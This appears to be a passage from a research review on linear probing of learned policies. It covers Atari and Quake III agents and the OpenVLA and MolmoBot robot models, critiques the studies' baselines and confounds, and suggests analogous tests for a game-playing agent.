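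Probes of agents trained by reinforcement learning have given mixed results. Anand and colleagues trained linear probes on Atari agents that had learned from 50 million frames of play, and the probes did poorly compared with the baselines, a result they call preliminary. Jaderberg and colleagues got high probe scores for several hidden features with their Quake III agent, using 4.5 million game situations and keeping whole episodes together when they split the data. The games, networks and methods all differ, so these studies don't establish how the training objective affects what a probe can find.

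### Robot policies with simulator labels

The closest labelled evidence from an imitation-learned policy comes from robotics. OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model, takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a robot movement. It learned from nearly a million demonstrations on real robots. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran it in a simulator on ten tasks that involve putting a bowl on a plate. The simulator supplied yes-or-no labels for facts such as whether the robot had grasped the bowl or whether the bowl was on the plate.

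The researchers recorded five successful episodes per task and trained linear probes on all 33 sets of hidden activations. They kept whole episodes together and removed any label that was true in less than 1% or more than 99% of training frames. Accuracy was above 90% at most layers and clearly lower at the first. They did not find the pattern they had expected, in which facts about objects would be easiest to read in earlier layers and facts about actions in later ones.

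The 90% accuracy is hard to interpret without the majority rate for each label, since a label that is false in 95% of frames would pass the filter. The tasks also have almost the same layout, with only the two bowls starting in different places. A probe could therefore predict many labels by identifying the task from the instruction and estimating how far the robot had got. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of variety made probing easier and may have hidden differences between layers. Testing a predictor that receives only the task and the elapsed time would show how much of the accuracy those two inputs explain. Even a much better probe score would not show that the policy uses the information, since the robots described earlier that picked up the wrong object also encoded the right one.

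*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) avoids some of these problems. It studied MolmoBot, a newer policy of the same type, in simulated houses, and tested the probes on houses not used to train them. The researchers moved the robot's arm and the target object directly to new places to vary position independently of the usual course of a task. Linear probes on the part of the network that processes images and instructions reached an $R^2$ of 0.92 for the gripper's position and 0.75 for the target's. This part receives no readings from the robot's joints, so it must infer both positions from the images.

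The distance between gripper and target had two separate codes, one for distances below 15 cm and one for 15–70 cm. Removing 32 directions that encode far distances reduced the $R^2$ for far distances from 0.84 to almost zero, while the $R^2$ for near distances stayed at 0.71. A shooter policy might also encode close and distant enemies differently, so it makes sense to fit a separate probe for each range before concluding that the policy doesn't represent distance.

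They also tested whether their contact probe detected contact itself or just the moment when it usually happens. The probe was 91.3% accurate in normal episodes. When they moved the object to cause an early touch or make it slip from the gripper, accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. By contrast, a probe for the stage of the task depended partly on movement. When they froze the arm as it reached for an object, the probe often classified the stage as grasping. In a game, a probe for "in combat" could similarly be detecting that the player has stopped walking. Holding the player still in an empty room would test for this.
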